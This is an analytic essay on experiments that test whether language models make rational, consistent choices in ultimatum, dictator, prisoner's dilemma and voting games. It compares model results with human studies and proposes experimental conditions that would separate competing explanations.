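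The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third, plainly inferior investment. The addition changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original investments over the other, which it should not have done. On this measure, the models' scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.503. Most models also favoured one letter over the other when both investments were identical. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not, and that this instability affects choices only when the model is close to indifferent.

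This matters for the ultimatum experiment because an acceptance rate partly measures strength of preference. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 might mean that the extra turn weakened GPT-4's preference for accepting without reversing it. That would still be inconsistent, since the extra turn should not matter to somebody who cares only about final payoffs, but it would be a milder failure than preferring to get nothing.

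Buchanan and Foster tested models that answered immediately, but models may choose more rationally if they reason first. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models often violated the axioms of expected utility theory, but that those using more reasoning tokens did so much less often. He also cites Wen (2025), who found that giving a model a specialist role, such as "economist", made it much less consistent with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

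Because a model's choices can depend on the role it is given, its answers may not all belong to one player, a problem that doesn't come up with people. A model that plays a miser in one prompt and a philanthropist in another hasn't meaningfully contradicted itself. Andrews's solution is to fix the role for each batch of questions and require consistency only within that batch. In the ultimatum experiment, this means giving the player the same description and stated goal in both games.

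An apparent inconsistency can also come from a mistaken belief, such as a responder's belief that she will get another turn. In other settings, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asks a model for its beliefs as well as observing its choices, then works out how much of its loss comes from false beliefs and how much from its preferences. An experimenter could similarly ask the model here what each player will receive if it rejects the offer.

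### The goal in the prompt

*STEER* (2024), a benchmark of economic decision-making, defines a rational agent as one that makes good decisions given its interests and knowledge. A language model usually acts for someone else, who can tell it what those interests are. If the prompt states them, the experimenter doesn't have to guess.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that pay for the tools they use, defines an agent's utility as its reward minus λ times the total cost of its actions, where λ is the weight given to cost. The reward is R for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and going over budget counts as infinitely bad. Suppose R is 10 and λ is 1. A search that costs 1 and finds the answer 60% of the time is worth 5 on average, while asking a person, which costs 8 and always works, is worth 2. An agent that goes straight to the person has made a mistake, even if it says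 that it values accuracy, because R and λ already set how much a correct answer is worth relative to cost.

A clear goal doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) told two models what an item was worth to them and had them bid in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding the true value is the dominant choice. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one (3.3%), though its other bids were close. Bidding slightly off the true value loses nothing unless a rival's bid falls in the gap, so the second model may have lost little, whereas rejecting an offer of 2 units in an ultimatum game always loses 2 units.

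The goals in ultimatum experiments have been less clear. A player told both to maximise its payoff and to be fair, as in some of Guo's prompts, could justify either accepting or rejecting an offer of 2. Published accounts of how models respond to low offers also conflict. Albayaydh and Zhao write that models reject such offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers, but cite no particular study. Zheng and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4 rejected low offers more often than theory predicts, whereas Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted them in the two-turn game. Differences in the stated goal could explain much of this disagreement.

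When the prompt states no goal, current models differ widely, but mainly in games where they can help or harm the other player. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games with no system prompt. The models performed similarly in games of competition, coordination and strategic depth, with coordination scores, for instance, ranging only from 0.62 to 0.85. In games of cooperation, however, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%.

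One likely reason is that the three standards tend to agree in purely competitive games. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player can't be generous without losing, and there is no joint benefit to pursue. In a cooperative game, models with different preferences, such as a selfish one and a fair-minded one, should often choose differently even if they reason equally well. The same is true of the responder's decision in the ultimatum game, because rejecting an offer hurts both players.

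The clearest comparison with the ultimatum game is the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's standard version, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the dominant choice for a player who wants only points, and in the tenth and last round there is no future cooperation to protect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most of the earlier rounds of the cooperation games but never in the last, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round.

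By the standard of payoff maximisation, Claude Opus 4.6 made a mistake in more than half of those rounds. But Fehr and Schmidt's model can explain its choices. If a player expects the other to cooperate, cooperating gives her 3 and defecting gives her 5 − 5b, since she would be 5 points ahead. She should therefore cooperate if b is at least 0.4. If she expects the other to defect, she should defect too. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. A player with b of at least 0.4 would behave roughly this way if she expected opponents to repeat their last move.

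These figures can't show whether the model has a stable preference for fairness or just treats an open-ended game as a cue to cooperate. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale, and the most capable models played each game only once against each opponent.

An experimenter repeating the ultimatum test could separate these possibilities by running the full sweep in both games twice, once with no stated goal and once with an instruction to end the game with as much money as possible. If the model stops rejecting low offers when given the instruction, it could work out the best choice all along but had been pursuing a different goal. If it keeps rejecting them, fairness or wounded pride can't justify the choice, because the instruction made money the only goal.

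## When two versions of a game are properly matched

The argument's second premise is that the two-turn and three-turn games differ only in ways that should not affect the responder's choice. But in the three-turn game the final responder has already been through two turns, and GPT-4 may have reacted to something in those turns.

### Two kinds of matched variant

Some matched variants are same-answer variants, in which the right choice stays the same. An experimenter might rename "accept" and "reject" as "option J" and "option K", multiply all the payoffs by 100, or add a turn before the final offer.

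In changed-answer variants, the right choice changes in a known direction. Suppose the responder gets 3 units instead of nothing when she rejects an offer. If she wants only money, she should now reject offers of 1 and 2, and an offer of 3 leaves her indifferent. If the responder instead loses her power to refuse, the proposer no longer needs her agreement, so he has no reason to offer more than before and may well offer less.

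A good test uses both same-answer variants and variants that change the answer. A model that accepts every offer passes all the same-answer variants without comparing payoffs, but it also accepts offers of 1 and 2 when a rejection pays 3. A model that rejects low offers whenever a game looks unfamiliar is correct when a rejection pays 3, but it also rejects them when the experimenter has merely added a turn. The table shows how each model would respond to an offer of 2.

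| Responder | Two-turn game | One turn added | Rejection pays her 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the payoffs | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Accepts everything | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Grows wary in unfamiliar games | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| GPT-4 | accepts | accepts less often than higher offers | not tested |

When the sum of money in a game grows, whether the right answer stays the same can depend on what the player wants. A responder who wants only money still accepts any positive offer. A responder of the Fehr and Schmidt type still accepts offers above the same percentage, because her penalty grows in proportion to the sum. But if accepting an insulting offer hurts a responder's pride as much as losing 2.5 units of money, whatever the sum, she rejects 2 out of 10 and accepts 20 out of 100. When Bianchi and colleagues increased the sum in the longer version of their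 game, Player 1's average share rose, reaching almost 79% at $10 billion. They point out that the rational strategy should not depend on the sum, which is true if the players want only money. But people also turn down fewer offers when more is at stake, and this would be reasonable if the hurt to their pride stayed fixed as the sum grew.

Renaming can matter to people too. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes experiments in which Alvin Roth and his collaborators had pairs of people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. When both players knew both prizes, they often gave the $5 player more than half the tickets. That player received about 65 tickets on average, roughly halfway between an equal division and the 80 tickets that would equalise the players' expected winnings. In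 another condition, the players knew each other's prizes only in chips, which each could privately exchange for money. The game had the same structure, but the agreements averaged close to 50–50. Roth and his collaborators concluded that money, unlike chips, had a meaning for the players outside the laboratory.

### Removing the responder's veto

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested a changed-answer variant on ten models, the newest from 2025. Each model made offers in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where the other player must accept whatever the proposer gives. The sum ranged from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. They told each model that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees, and asked for 150 answers in each combination, or 3,000 per model.

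The prediction is that a proposer who wants only money will offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. It also holds for generous proposers. Suppose a proposer's favourite split, when nobody can refuse it, gives the other player 3 units out of 10. If he offers 2 in the ultimatum game, he gets a split he likes less if it is accepted, and he is at least as likely to end up with nothing as if he had offered 3. So he should never offer less than 3. This argument assumes only that he cares about nothing but the final payoffs, that he prefers his favourite split to both players getting nothing, and that responders are no more likely to accept a lower offer than a higher one. Comparing offers across the two games is a fairer test of rationality than checking whether a proposer offers the minimum, because it doesn't require selfishness.

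Five of the ten models offered more when the responder could refuse. The table gives the average share of the sum, weighting the five sums equally.

| Model | Gave in dictator game | Offered in ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
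| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |

(The model names may not all be right. The study's own list of software identifiers gives Claude Opus 4.5 where the results say Opus 4.1, and GPT-5 where they say GPT-5.1.)

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models failed to distinguish between the two games. This doesn't fit Kimi K1.5, which treated them very differently but changed its offer in the wrong direction. The prompts may explain why. Polachek and colleagues took their instructions from an experiment in India whose designers had worded them to encourage low offers. The ultimatum prompt explains at length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. The dictator prompt recommends the minimum more briefly. With sums of 20 and 200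 rupees, Kimi followed the ultimatum prompt's advice and offered exactly 1 rupee in all 600 answers. The longer advice may have influenced it more than the veto did.

A same-answer variant in the study makes this more plausible. Both prompts begin with a request to respond as if human. In a second version of the ultimatum prompt, Polachek and colleagues repeated that request near the end and changed nothing else. They estimate that the repetition raised Kimi's offers by about 30% of the sum, as much as the difference between its two games. It raised Claude Opus 4.1's offers by about 21% of the sum and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 7%. If repeating a request can change offers this much, a difference between two prompts that vary in several ways is weak evidence about the veto.

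Some models' results also varied oddly with the sum at stake, which can't be seen in the averages. As dictator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees but exactly a fifth of 2,000, in all 300 answers for each sum. In the ultimatum game it offered 40% of both 200 and 2,000 rupees, so it failed the test at 200 and passed at 2,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed at every sum except 200,000. An experimenter who used only one sum might have reached the opposite conclusion about either model, however many times she repeated the question.

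### Changing one thing at a time

A series of voting games shows how to avoid the problem with the prompts. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, plays three representatives, each told to get the most points for its own group. One representative asks for a plan, and another chooses the single plan that all three then vote on. If any of them votes no, every group gets its fallback payoff.

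In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The proposer could have chosen a plan that gave them 57, 47 and 50, which would have left every group better off, but it chose one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative, whose group would have done worse than under the fallback, voted no, so the proposer's group got 41.

Ali wanted to know whether proposers would do better if they could see how many groups gained under each plan. In the first experiment, two copies of the proposer faced each of 60 games. One copy received the standard instructions. The other also received the counts, an explanation of them, and a reminder that the plan needed three yes votes. The representatives passed a plan that benefited everyone in 1 of the 60 games with the standard instructions and in 37 with the additions. Either the counts or the reminder could have caused the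 improvement, since the second copy received both.

In the second experiment, both copies received the explanation and the reminder, but only one received the counts. The representatives passed a plan that benefited everyone in 6 of 60 games without the counts and 31 of 60 with them. The counts were the only difference between the prompts, so they must have caused the improvement unless it was due to chance. Comparing the two experiments doesn't establish that the reminder caused the rest of the first improvement because, as Ali points out, the experiments used different games and ran at different times.

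To judge whether chance could explain the result, Ali compared the two copies within each game:

| Plan benefiting everyone passes | Number of games |
|---|---|
| With and without the counts | 5 |
| Only with the counts | 26 |
| Only without the counts | 1 |
| In neither case | 28 |

The 33 games in which both copies had the same result say nothing about which condition was better. If the counts made no difference, each of the other 27 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 26 to 1, in either direction, is

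2 × (1 + 27) / 2^27 = 56 / 134,217,728 ≈ 0.0000004.

The 1 in the brackets is the one way all 27 games could favour the counts, and the 27 is the number of ways all but one could. The 2 covers the same results in the opposite direction. Comparing copies within a game also makes easy and hard games equally common in both conditions. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Ali estimates an improvement of 41.7 percentage points, with a conservative 95% interval from 18.8 to 58.5.

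This comparison is well matched, but it doesn't establish that the proposer worked out how the others would vote. It could have succeeded by choosing any plan marked with a 3. A changed-answer variant using majority rule would help distinguish these explanations. Two yes votes would then be enough, so a proposer that wants points should go back to the plan that gives it 77 points, while one that just looks for a 3 would not. Ali did not test the counts with binding votes under majority rule.

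He did vary the voting rule in an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, and it adapted poorly. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 final offers passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense. Such offers were unlikely to pass when the rule changed to unanimity, so the proposer should have chosen the one compromise available. It did so in only 2 of 24 cases.

The Qwen voters did much better than the proposers. In the second experiment, they approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone, and the representative who stood to lose voted against each of the other 83. The right vote depended on how the offer compared with the fallback, so a model that always voted yes would have failed. However, the prompt showed each voter the two payoffs side by side, and Ali had already screened the model on this kind of choice.

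### What the extra turn changes

The comparison between the two-turn and three-turn games is more like Ali's first experiment than his second, because adding a turn changes several things at once.

First, the final responder has already made an offer of her own. If she opened by offering 5 and keeping 5, a counter-offer that leaves her 2 may look poor by comparison, even though her own proposal is no longer available. This is anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by comparing it with an earlier one. Bianchi and colleagues found signs of it in GPT-4 when it bought and sold objects. Higher opening prices from the seller tended to lead to higher final prices, with a rank correlation of 0.716, where 1 would mean that a higher opening price always went with a higher final price.

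The other player has also refused that offer and made a counter-offer. If the counter-offer is low, the responder may see it as hostile and reject it for that reason, as theories of intention-based preferences allow.

The last difference is that the responder in the three-turn game has to keep track of the deadline. She has just seen a player reject an offer and the game continue, so she may think the same will happen again, whereas in the two-turn game no other offer is ever possible. Suppose she believes there is a probability r of another turn, in which she would get 5. Rejecting is then worth 5r to her, and she should reject any offer below that. If r is 0.3, she rejects 1 and accepts 2. If r is 0.7, she rejects 1, 2 and 3. When her belief varies from trial to trial, her acceptance rate rises gradually with the offer, much as GPT-4's did, even though each rejection is rational given what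 she believes at the time.

There is some reason to suspect this kind of confusion. Bianchi and colleagues describe models failing to understand that an acceptance ends the game. That mistake would not in itself make a player reject low offers, but it shows that the models could not be relied on to know when a game was over. The wording of the prompt may have added to the confusion. In the complete prompt they print, which is for the resource-trading game, a player uses the same label to refuse an offer as to wait for a new one. If the ultimatum prompt used that label too, a model that rejected the final offer would have written something that also meant "wait". Having the models write down the turn number should have helped, but Bianchi and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 got it right.

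### People in longer bargaining games

Experiments on people show that earlier turns can affect later choices. In *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) found that players who had been responders in the 100-pence game and then became proposers typically made lower opening offers than the original proposers had, under the same rules.

This began a dispute about what such experiments measure. According to Zwick and Mak's *Gaming with Fairness*, Binmore and his colleagues thought that people facing an unfamiliar game default to an equal split, then abandon it once they understand their strategic advantages. Werner Güth and his colleagues thought that concern for a fair distribution largely prevents people from exploiting such advantages.

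Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, tested backward induction on games with alternating offers in which delay made the money worth less, and found that it predicted behaviour poorly. The most revealing evidence came from players who rejected an offer and then proposed a split that was worth less to them. Suppose the pot is 10 but shrinks to 5 after a rejection. Player 1 offers 3. Player 2 refuses, then proposes an equal split of the remaining 5, which would give her 2.5. She can't be holding out for more money, because even if Player 1 agreed, she would get less than the 3 she turned down.

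Zwick and Mak report that such counter-offers were common in both this study and a later one by Kahn and Murnighan. Both pairs of researchers thought that people disliked unfair treatment and looked for the smallest offer the other side would tolerate, and neither concluded that people were simply trying to be fair. Ochs and Roth also found a similar pattern in data from earlier experiments, which may help explain why those experiments led to conflicting conclusions.

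Fehr and Schmidt's model can explain a counter-offer like this without reference to intentions. Accepting 3 out of 10 leaves Player 2 behind by 4, so it is worth 3 − 4a to her, where a measures how much she dislikes being behind. The equal split is worth 2.5, so she prefers this smaller sum if a is above 1/8. A player who accepts 1 unit out of 10 in the two-turn game must have an a of at most 1/8, so she should take the 3. Shrinking the pot would therefore be another way to check whether a language model's choices are consistent.

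Another experiment, by Weg and Zwick in 1994, shows that an option can matter even when rational players would ignore it. Pairs of people took turns proposing how to divide $20, and each round of delay cost one of them $2 and the other only $0.10. In theory, the player with the lower cost should get nearly everything. In half the games, a player could also quit, which left both with nothing apart from the costs they had already run up. Since quitting is worse than accepting any positive offer, the threat to quit isn't credible and should make no difference. Players quit in only 4 of the 108 games where they could. Yet by the third time people played, when the low-cost player moved first, that player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the option and in 0% of games with it.

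People behave differently in games that the standard theory treats as equivalent. If GPT-4 does the same, its choices depart from payoff maximisation, but this doesn't show that it has merely memorised a rule.

### Conditions that would separate the explanations

The three-turn result still has at least four possible explanations. GPT-4 may have had a rule for the classic game that it failed to apply to a longer one. It may have expected another turn, resented the refusal and the low counter-offer, or judged the counter-offer against its own opening proposal. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by running the same range of offers under four further conditions.

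1. **No history.** The rules still provide for three turns, but Player 1 has to pass on the first. Player 2 then makes the final offer on turn 2, and Player 1 answers on turn 3. The game is as long as before, but nobody has made or refused an earlier offer.
2. **An announced deadline.** Just before the final answer, the prompt states that this is the last move and that a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Following Ali's second experiment, the two-turn game should carry the same statement.
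3. **A counter-offer set by chance.** The software refuses every opening offer and draws the counter-offer at random, and the prompt says so. The responder has still made an offer and failed to get it, but she has nobody to blame.
4. **A comprehension question.** The experimenter asks whether either player can make another offer after a rejection, and what each would receive. Asking just before the choice would act as a reminder. NegotiationArena can reload saved games, so the experimenter can instead run two copies from the same point, with one making the choice and the other answering the question.

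Each explanation predicts a different pattern. In the first three columns of results, "yes" means the model accepts low offers about as readily as it does in the two-turn game.

| Explanation | No history | Announced deadline | Offer set by chance | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule does not carry over to longer games | no | no | no | right |
| The model expects another turn | no | yes | no | wrong |
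| It resents the refusal or the counter-offer | yes | no | yes | right |
| It is anchored to its own opening offer | yes | no | no | right |

Two of the explanations could both be true, in which case several conditions would each raise acceptance part of the way. The announcement could also make the game look more like the classic ultimatum game and so prompt the model to recall the textbook answer. That would be the more likely reason if the model accepted more low offers after the announcement but had answered the comprehension question correctly without it. But a model may answer the comprehension question correctly and still fail to use the rule when choosing.

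The right answer is the same in all four conditions, so a model that accepts every offer would pass them. A four-turn game would identify such a model. Suppose Player 2 offers 2 on turn 2, as in the three-turn game, but Player 1 can now reject it and make one more offer, which Player 2 must accept or refuse. Player 1 can expect 9 from that offer by backward induction, and even an equal split would bring 5. Player 1 should therefore accept 2 in the three-turn game and reject it in the four-turn game, although the games are identical up to that point except for the stated number of turns. If a model accepts 2 equally often in both, the deadline isn't affecting its choice.

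## Varying the offer: what an acceptance curve shows

The argument's third premise is that the acceptance curves show what rule GPT-4 was following. A single offer could not have shown this. If an experimenter tests only an offer of 5 units out of 10, a payoff maximiser, a responder who insists on an equal split and one who accepts everything will all accept. If she tests only an offer of 2 and the model refuses, it may have a threshold at 3 or at 5, it may refuse everything, or it may have made a mistake.

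Varying the offer separates most of these responders. A responder who accepts everything has a flat curve at 1. A payoff maximiser who never makes mistakes has the same curve, except perhaps at an offer of 0, where both answers pay the same. Distinguishing these two requires a changed-answer variant, such as one that pays the responder for rejecting. A responder with a fairness threshold, such as one with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, has a curve with a step at that threshold. A responder who chooses at random has a flat curve at 0.5, or at another height if she favours one of the answers.

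If the threshold varies from trial to trial, the acceptance curve has a gradual slope instead of the step. For example, if the threshold is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the responder accepts an offer of 1 in a fifth of trials, an offer of 2 in two fifths, and so on. But a responder who has no threshold and makes mistakes can also produce a gradual slope.

### Choice with error

Economists often describe error-prone choice with the logit model, in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of accepting an offer x is

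P(accept x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kU(x))),

where U(x) is how much better accepting is for the responder than rejecting, and k is her sensitivity to that difference. If k is 0, she chooses at random. As k grows, she comes closer to always making the better choice.

For a selfish responder, U(x) is just x. For a responder with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences and a = 1, it is x − (10 − 2x), or 3x − 10, for offers up to half. With k = 1, the two accept at these rates:

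| Offer | Selfish responder | Responder with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The selfish responder accepts more often as the offer rises, even though she doesn't care about fairness. She loses less by refusing 1 unit than by refusing 3, so she makes the first mistake more often. A rising curve alone therefore doesn't show a concern for fairness.

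The height of the curve is more informative. Whatever the value of k, a selfish responder with this kind of error accepts every positive offer more than half the time. If a model accepts an offer of 2 clearly less than half the time, something other than selfishness and error must be affecting its choices.

The steepness of the curve, by contrast, can mislead. A selfish responder with k = 3 has a curve exactly as steep as that of the fair-minded responder in the table, but hers crosses one half at an offer of 0, while the other crosses at 3.33. To estimate k and a separately, an experimenter can convert each acceptance rate P into log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which for offers up to half equal

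k(1 + 2a)x − 10ka.

Suppose a model accepts an offer of 1 unit in 27% of trials and an offer of 3 units in 73%. The log odds of acceptance are about −1 and 1, so they rise by 1 for each extra unit and would be −2 at an offer of 0. So 10ka = 2 and k(1 + 2a) = 1, which gives k = 0.6 and a = 1/3.

This calculation assumes that the model has no leaning towards either answer. A selfish responder with k = 1 and a fixed leaning towards "reject", of −2 in log odds, would have the same curve up to an offer of 5. Such a leaning is plausible, given the preference for particular letters that Buchanan and Foster found. An experimenter can check for it by swapping the order of the answers and replacing "accept" and "reject" with neutral labels.

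When the answer is a single token, a lower temperature also makes the acceptance curve steeper, but the curve still crosses 50% acceptance at the same offer. The crossing point is therefore better than the slope for comparing studies that used different temperatures.

In the two-turn game, GPT-4 accepted offers of 1 unit at a rate of about 1.0. A selfish responder would need a k of roughly 3 or more to do this, since k = 3 gives a rate of 0.95. In the three-turn game, GPT-4's acceptance rate rose with the offer. If the rate stayed above one half for every positive offer, GPT-4 may have had the same preferences in both games but chosen less reliably in the longer one. That would be a fifth explanation, besides a rule that failed to carry over, an expected extra turn, resentment and anchoring. If the rate for 1 or 2 units was clearly below one half, less reliable choice can't fully explain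 the result.

Bianchi and colleagues describe acceptance as falling with the amount, which fits both cases. The third premise is therefore too strong. A difference between the curves is evidence that GPT-4 treated the same offers differently in the two games, but several rules could have produced either curve.

### Curves from other models

An earlier paper, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), used a similar sweep to test whether models could imitate people. It gave five OpenAI models a short scenario in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The model then had to complete a sentence saying whether Ms. Huang accepts or rejects the offer. The scenarios covered every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and 10,000 pairs of names.

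The researchers took the probabilities that the model assigned to "accept" and "reject" and rescaled them to add up to 1, rather than sampling answers. This gives each point on the curve without sampling error, but it only works if the developer makes the probabilities available and the model answers without reasoning first.

The smaller models had flat curves, meaning the offer made almost no difference to their predictions. The largest, which Aher and colleagues call LM-5, followed human behaviour closely. It predicted that people would almost always accept half or more and rarely accept a tenth or less. These models are now several generations old, but the flat curves show why it is useful to vary the offer. Someone who tested a small model only with an offer of 1 might have mistaken a high acceptance rate for payoff maximisation, when the offer had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

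LM-5's curve was also an average over many pairs of names, each with its own curve. Pairs with an unusually high chance of agreeing on a $2 offer usually had one at $3 too, and the correlations across pairs between offers from $1 to $4 were all above 0.9. LM-5 predicted that men would accept $2 from a woman 60% of the time, but women would accept it from a man only 20% of the time. So part of the slope in the average curve came from differences between the imagined people. Aher and colleagues could detect this because they varied the names. When every trial uses the same prompt, as in a plain repetition of the ultimatum test, a varying threshold and a constant rate of error can look identical.

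The prompt was a question about what a named person would do, so LM-5's rising curve is evidence of what it had learned about people. The curve doesn't show that LM-5 would turn down $1 if it were playing for itself or for a user.

Reducing a curve to a single number can also make a model seem to care about fairness when it doesn't. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni recorded which offers Google's Gemma-7B accepted and summarised its answers by the "switching point", the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time. This was close to 1, which they take to mean that Gemma accepted any positive offer. Yet they estimate its dislike of getting less than the other player, the parameter a in Fehr and Schmidt's model, at 0.454.

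These two results are inconsistent. A responder with a = 0.454 should refuse any offer below 2.4 units out of 10, but one who accepts 1 unit can have an a of at most 0.125. Because 1 is the smallest positive offer, a completely selfish responder would also have a switching point of 1, so the switching point only sets an upper limit on a. It also doesn't show how reliably the model chose, because accepting 1 unit in 51% of trials gives the same switching point as accepting it in all of them.

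### Asking for the lowest acceptable offer

An experimenter can make the responder eleven different offers or ask her for the lowest one she would accept. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses the first method. Its prompt gives the model an offer out of 100 tokens and lists what each player will receive if the model accepts or rejects it, and the model then chooses. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the second, and the responder must give its minimum out of $100 as a whole number, with no other text.

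The second method needs far fewer answers and still produces a curve. The predicted acceptance rate at x is the share of answers that name x or less. If 40 answers out of 100 name 1 unit and 60 name 5, the curve is at 0.4 from 1 to 4 and at 1 from 5 upwards. The average minimum, 3.4, doesn't show this split. Asking for a minimum also assumes that anyone who accepts 2 will accept 3. Some people break that pattern when asked about each offer separately, and this method can't detect them.

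The standard theory treats the two methods as equivalent. Chen and Schonger argue in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* that this holds only if people care about nothing but money. For instance, a person may get some satisfaction from saying she would refuse an insulting offer, even if nobody ever makes her one.

The logit model gives another possible reason for a difference. Suppose a selfish responder with k = 1 thinks there is a 5% chance that the proposer will offer 1 unit. She would lose only 0.05 units on average by refusing that offer in advance, so she agrees to it with probability 0.51. If she had already received the offer, she would accept it with probability 0.73.

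Chen and Schonger tested the difference on people. In an online experiment with 50 cents to divide, half of the roughly 78 responders saw the actual offer, and the rest said in advance how they would answer every possible offer. The proposers did not know which method applied. Responders who saw the actual offer accepted 92% of the time, and those who answered in advance accepted 71% of the time.

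A laboratory experiment with 418 people and €1 at stake added a third group, who named their lowest acceptable offer. After adjusting for the size of the offer, Chen and Schonger found that people who answered in advance, either for each possible offer or by naming a minimum, were 18 percentage points less likely to accept than people who responded to an actual offer. The gap grew to 27 points when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject". People who named a minimum accepted about 4 points less often than those who answered for each offer.

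The adjustment in the laboratory experiment calls for some caution. People who answered in advance responded to every possible offer, including the lowest, while the others saw only the offers that proposers actually made. The main adjustment also assumes that acceptance rises in a straight line, but acceptance curves usually aren't straight. The online result is less affected by this problem, but its sample is small.

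Other studies of people are mixed on whether answering in advance changes their choices, and the direction of any change isn't settled. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons across many kinds of games and found no difference in 16, a difference in 4 and mixed results in 9. They also report that people punish others much less when they answer in advance. In one game, 42% of players paid a small cost to punish a selfish move that they had just seen, but nobody chose to do so when answering in advance. Rejecting a low offer is a form of punishment, so this suggests that people who answer in advance would accept more offers, but Chen and Schonger found that they accepted fewer. *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, an online experiment with over 8,000 participants that included a small ultimatum game, found no sign that the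 method changed the second player's preferences.

There is even less evidence for language models. A limited search found no study that asked the same model both questions under otherwise equal conditions. The nearest comparison is between two Gemma models. Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer in separate trials, while the newer and larger Gemma 3, when asked for its minimum, named about 20% of $10 on average. The difference could be due to the model, the prompt or the question.

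*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asked four models for the lowest offer they would accept out of $100 and collected 100 valid answers from each. GPT-4o named $1 every time. The small models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 also named lower amounts on average than human subjects, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. GPT-4o gave the answer a payoff maximiser would give, but the researchers did not then offer it $1 to see whether it would accept.

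Wang and colleagues also varied the prompt. Giving the models a persona, such as an occupation or an age, significantly changed their answers as responders in 52% of comparisons, a higher share than in any other role tested. Replacing the open question with 21 options changed the answers in 11 of 20 comparisons across the games. In the ultimatum game, however, the options went up in steps of $5 and did not include GPT-4o's usual answer of $1, so its answer had to change even if the format didn't affect its judgement.

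The largest set of answers to the minimum-offer question comes from Araujo and Uhlig. They asked six models for the lowest acceptable share of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and varied whether each player was a human or an AI. They aimed for at least 50 answers for each combination and discarded incomplete or inconsistent ones. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their estimates of how the minimum changes with each tenfold increase in the sum.

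| Model | Average minimum share | Estimate at $10 | Estimate at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 16% | 24% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 36% | 43% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 46% | 47% |

GPT-5 mini comes closest to maximising its payoff, and its answer doesn't change with the sum. The average for Llama 3.2 is misleading because the model demanded at least half in three of the four combinations of players, but accepted very low offers when both players were AIs.

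The prompts for human and AI responders differed in more than the type of responder. When the responder was an AI, the model had to predict its own behaviour by giving the lowest share "you would accept". When the responder was a human, the model had to advise on the lowest share "I should accept". Llama 3.2's minimum was about 30 percentage points higher when it was advising a human, and DeepSeek's was about 11 points lower, but either change could come from the wording.

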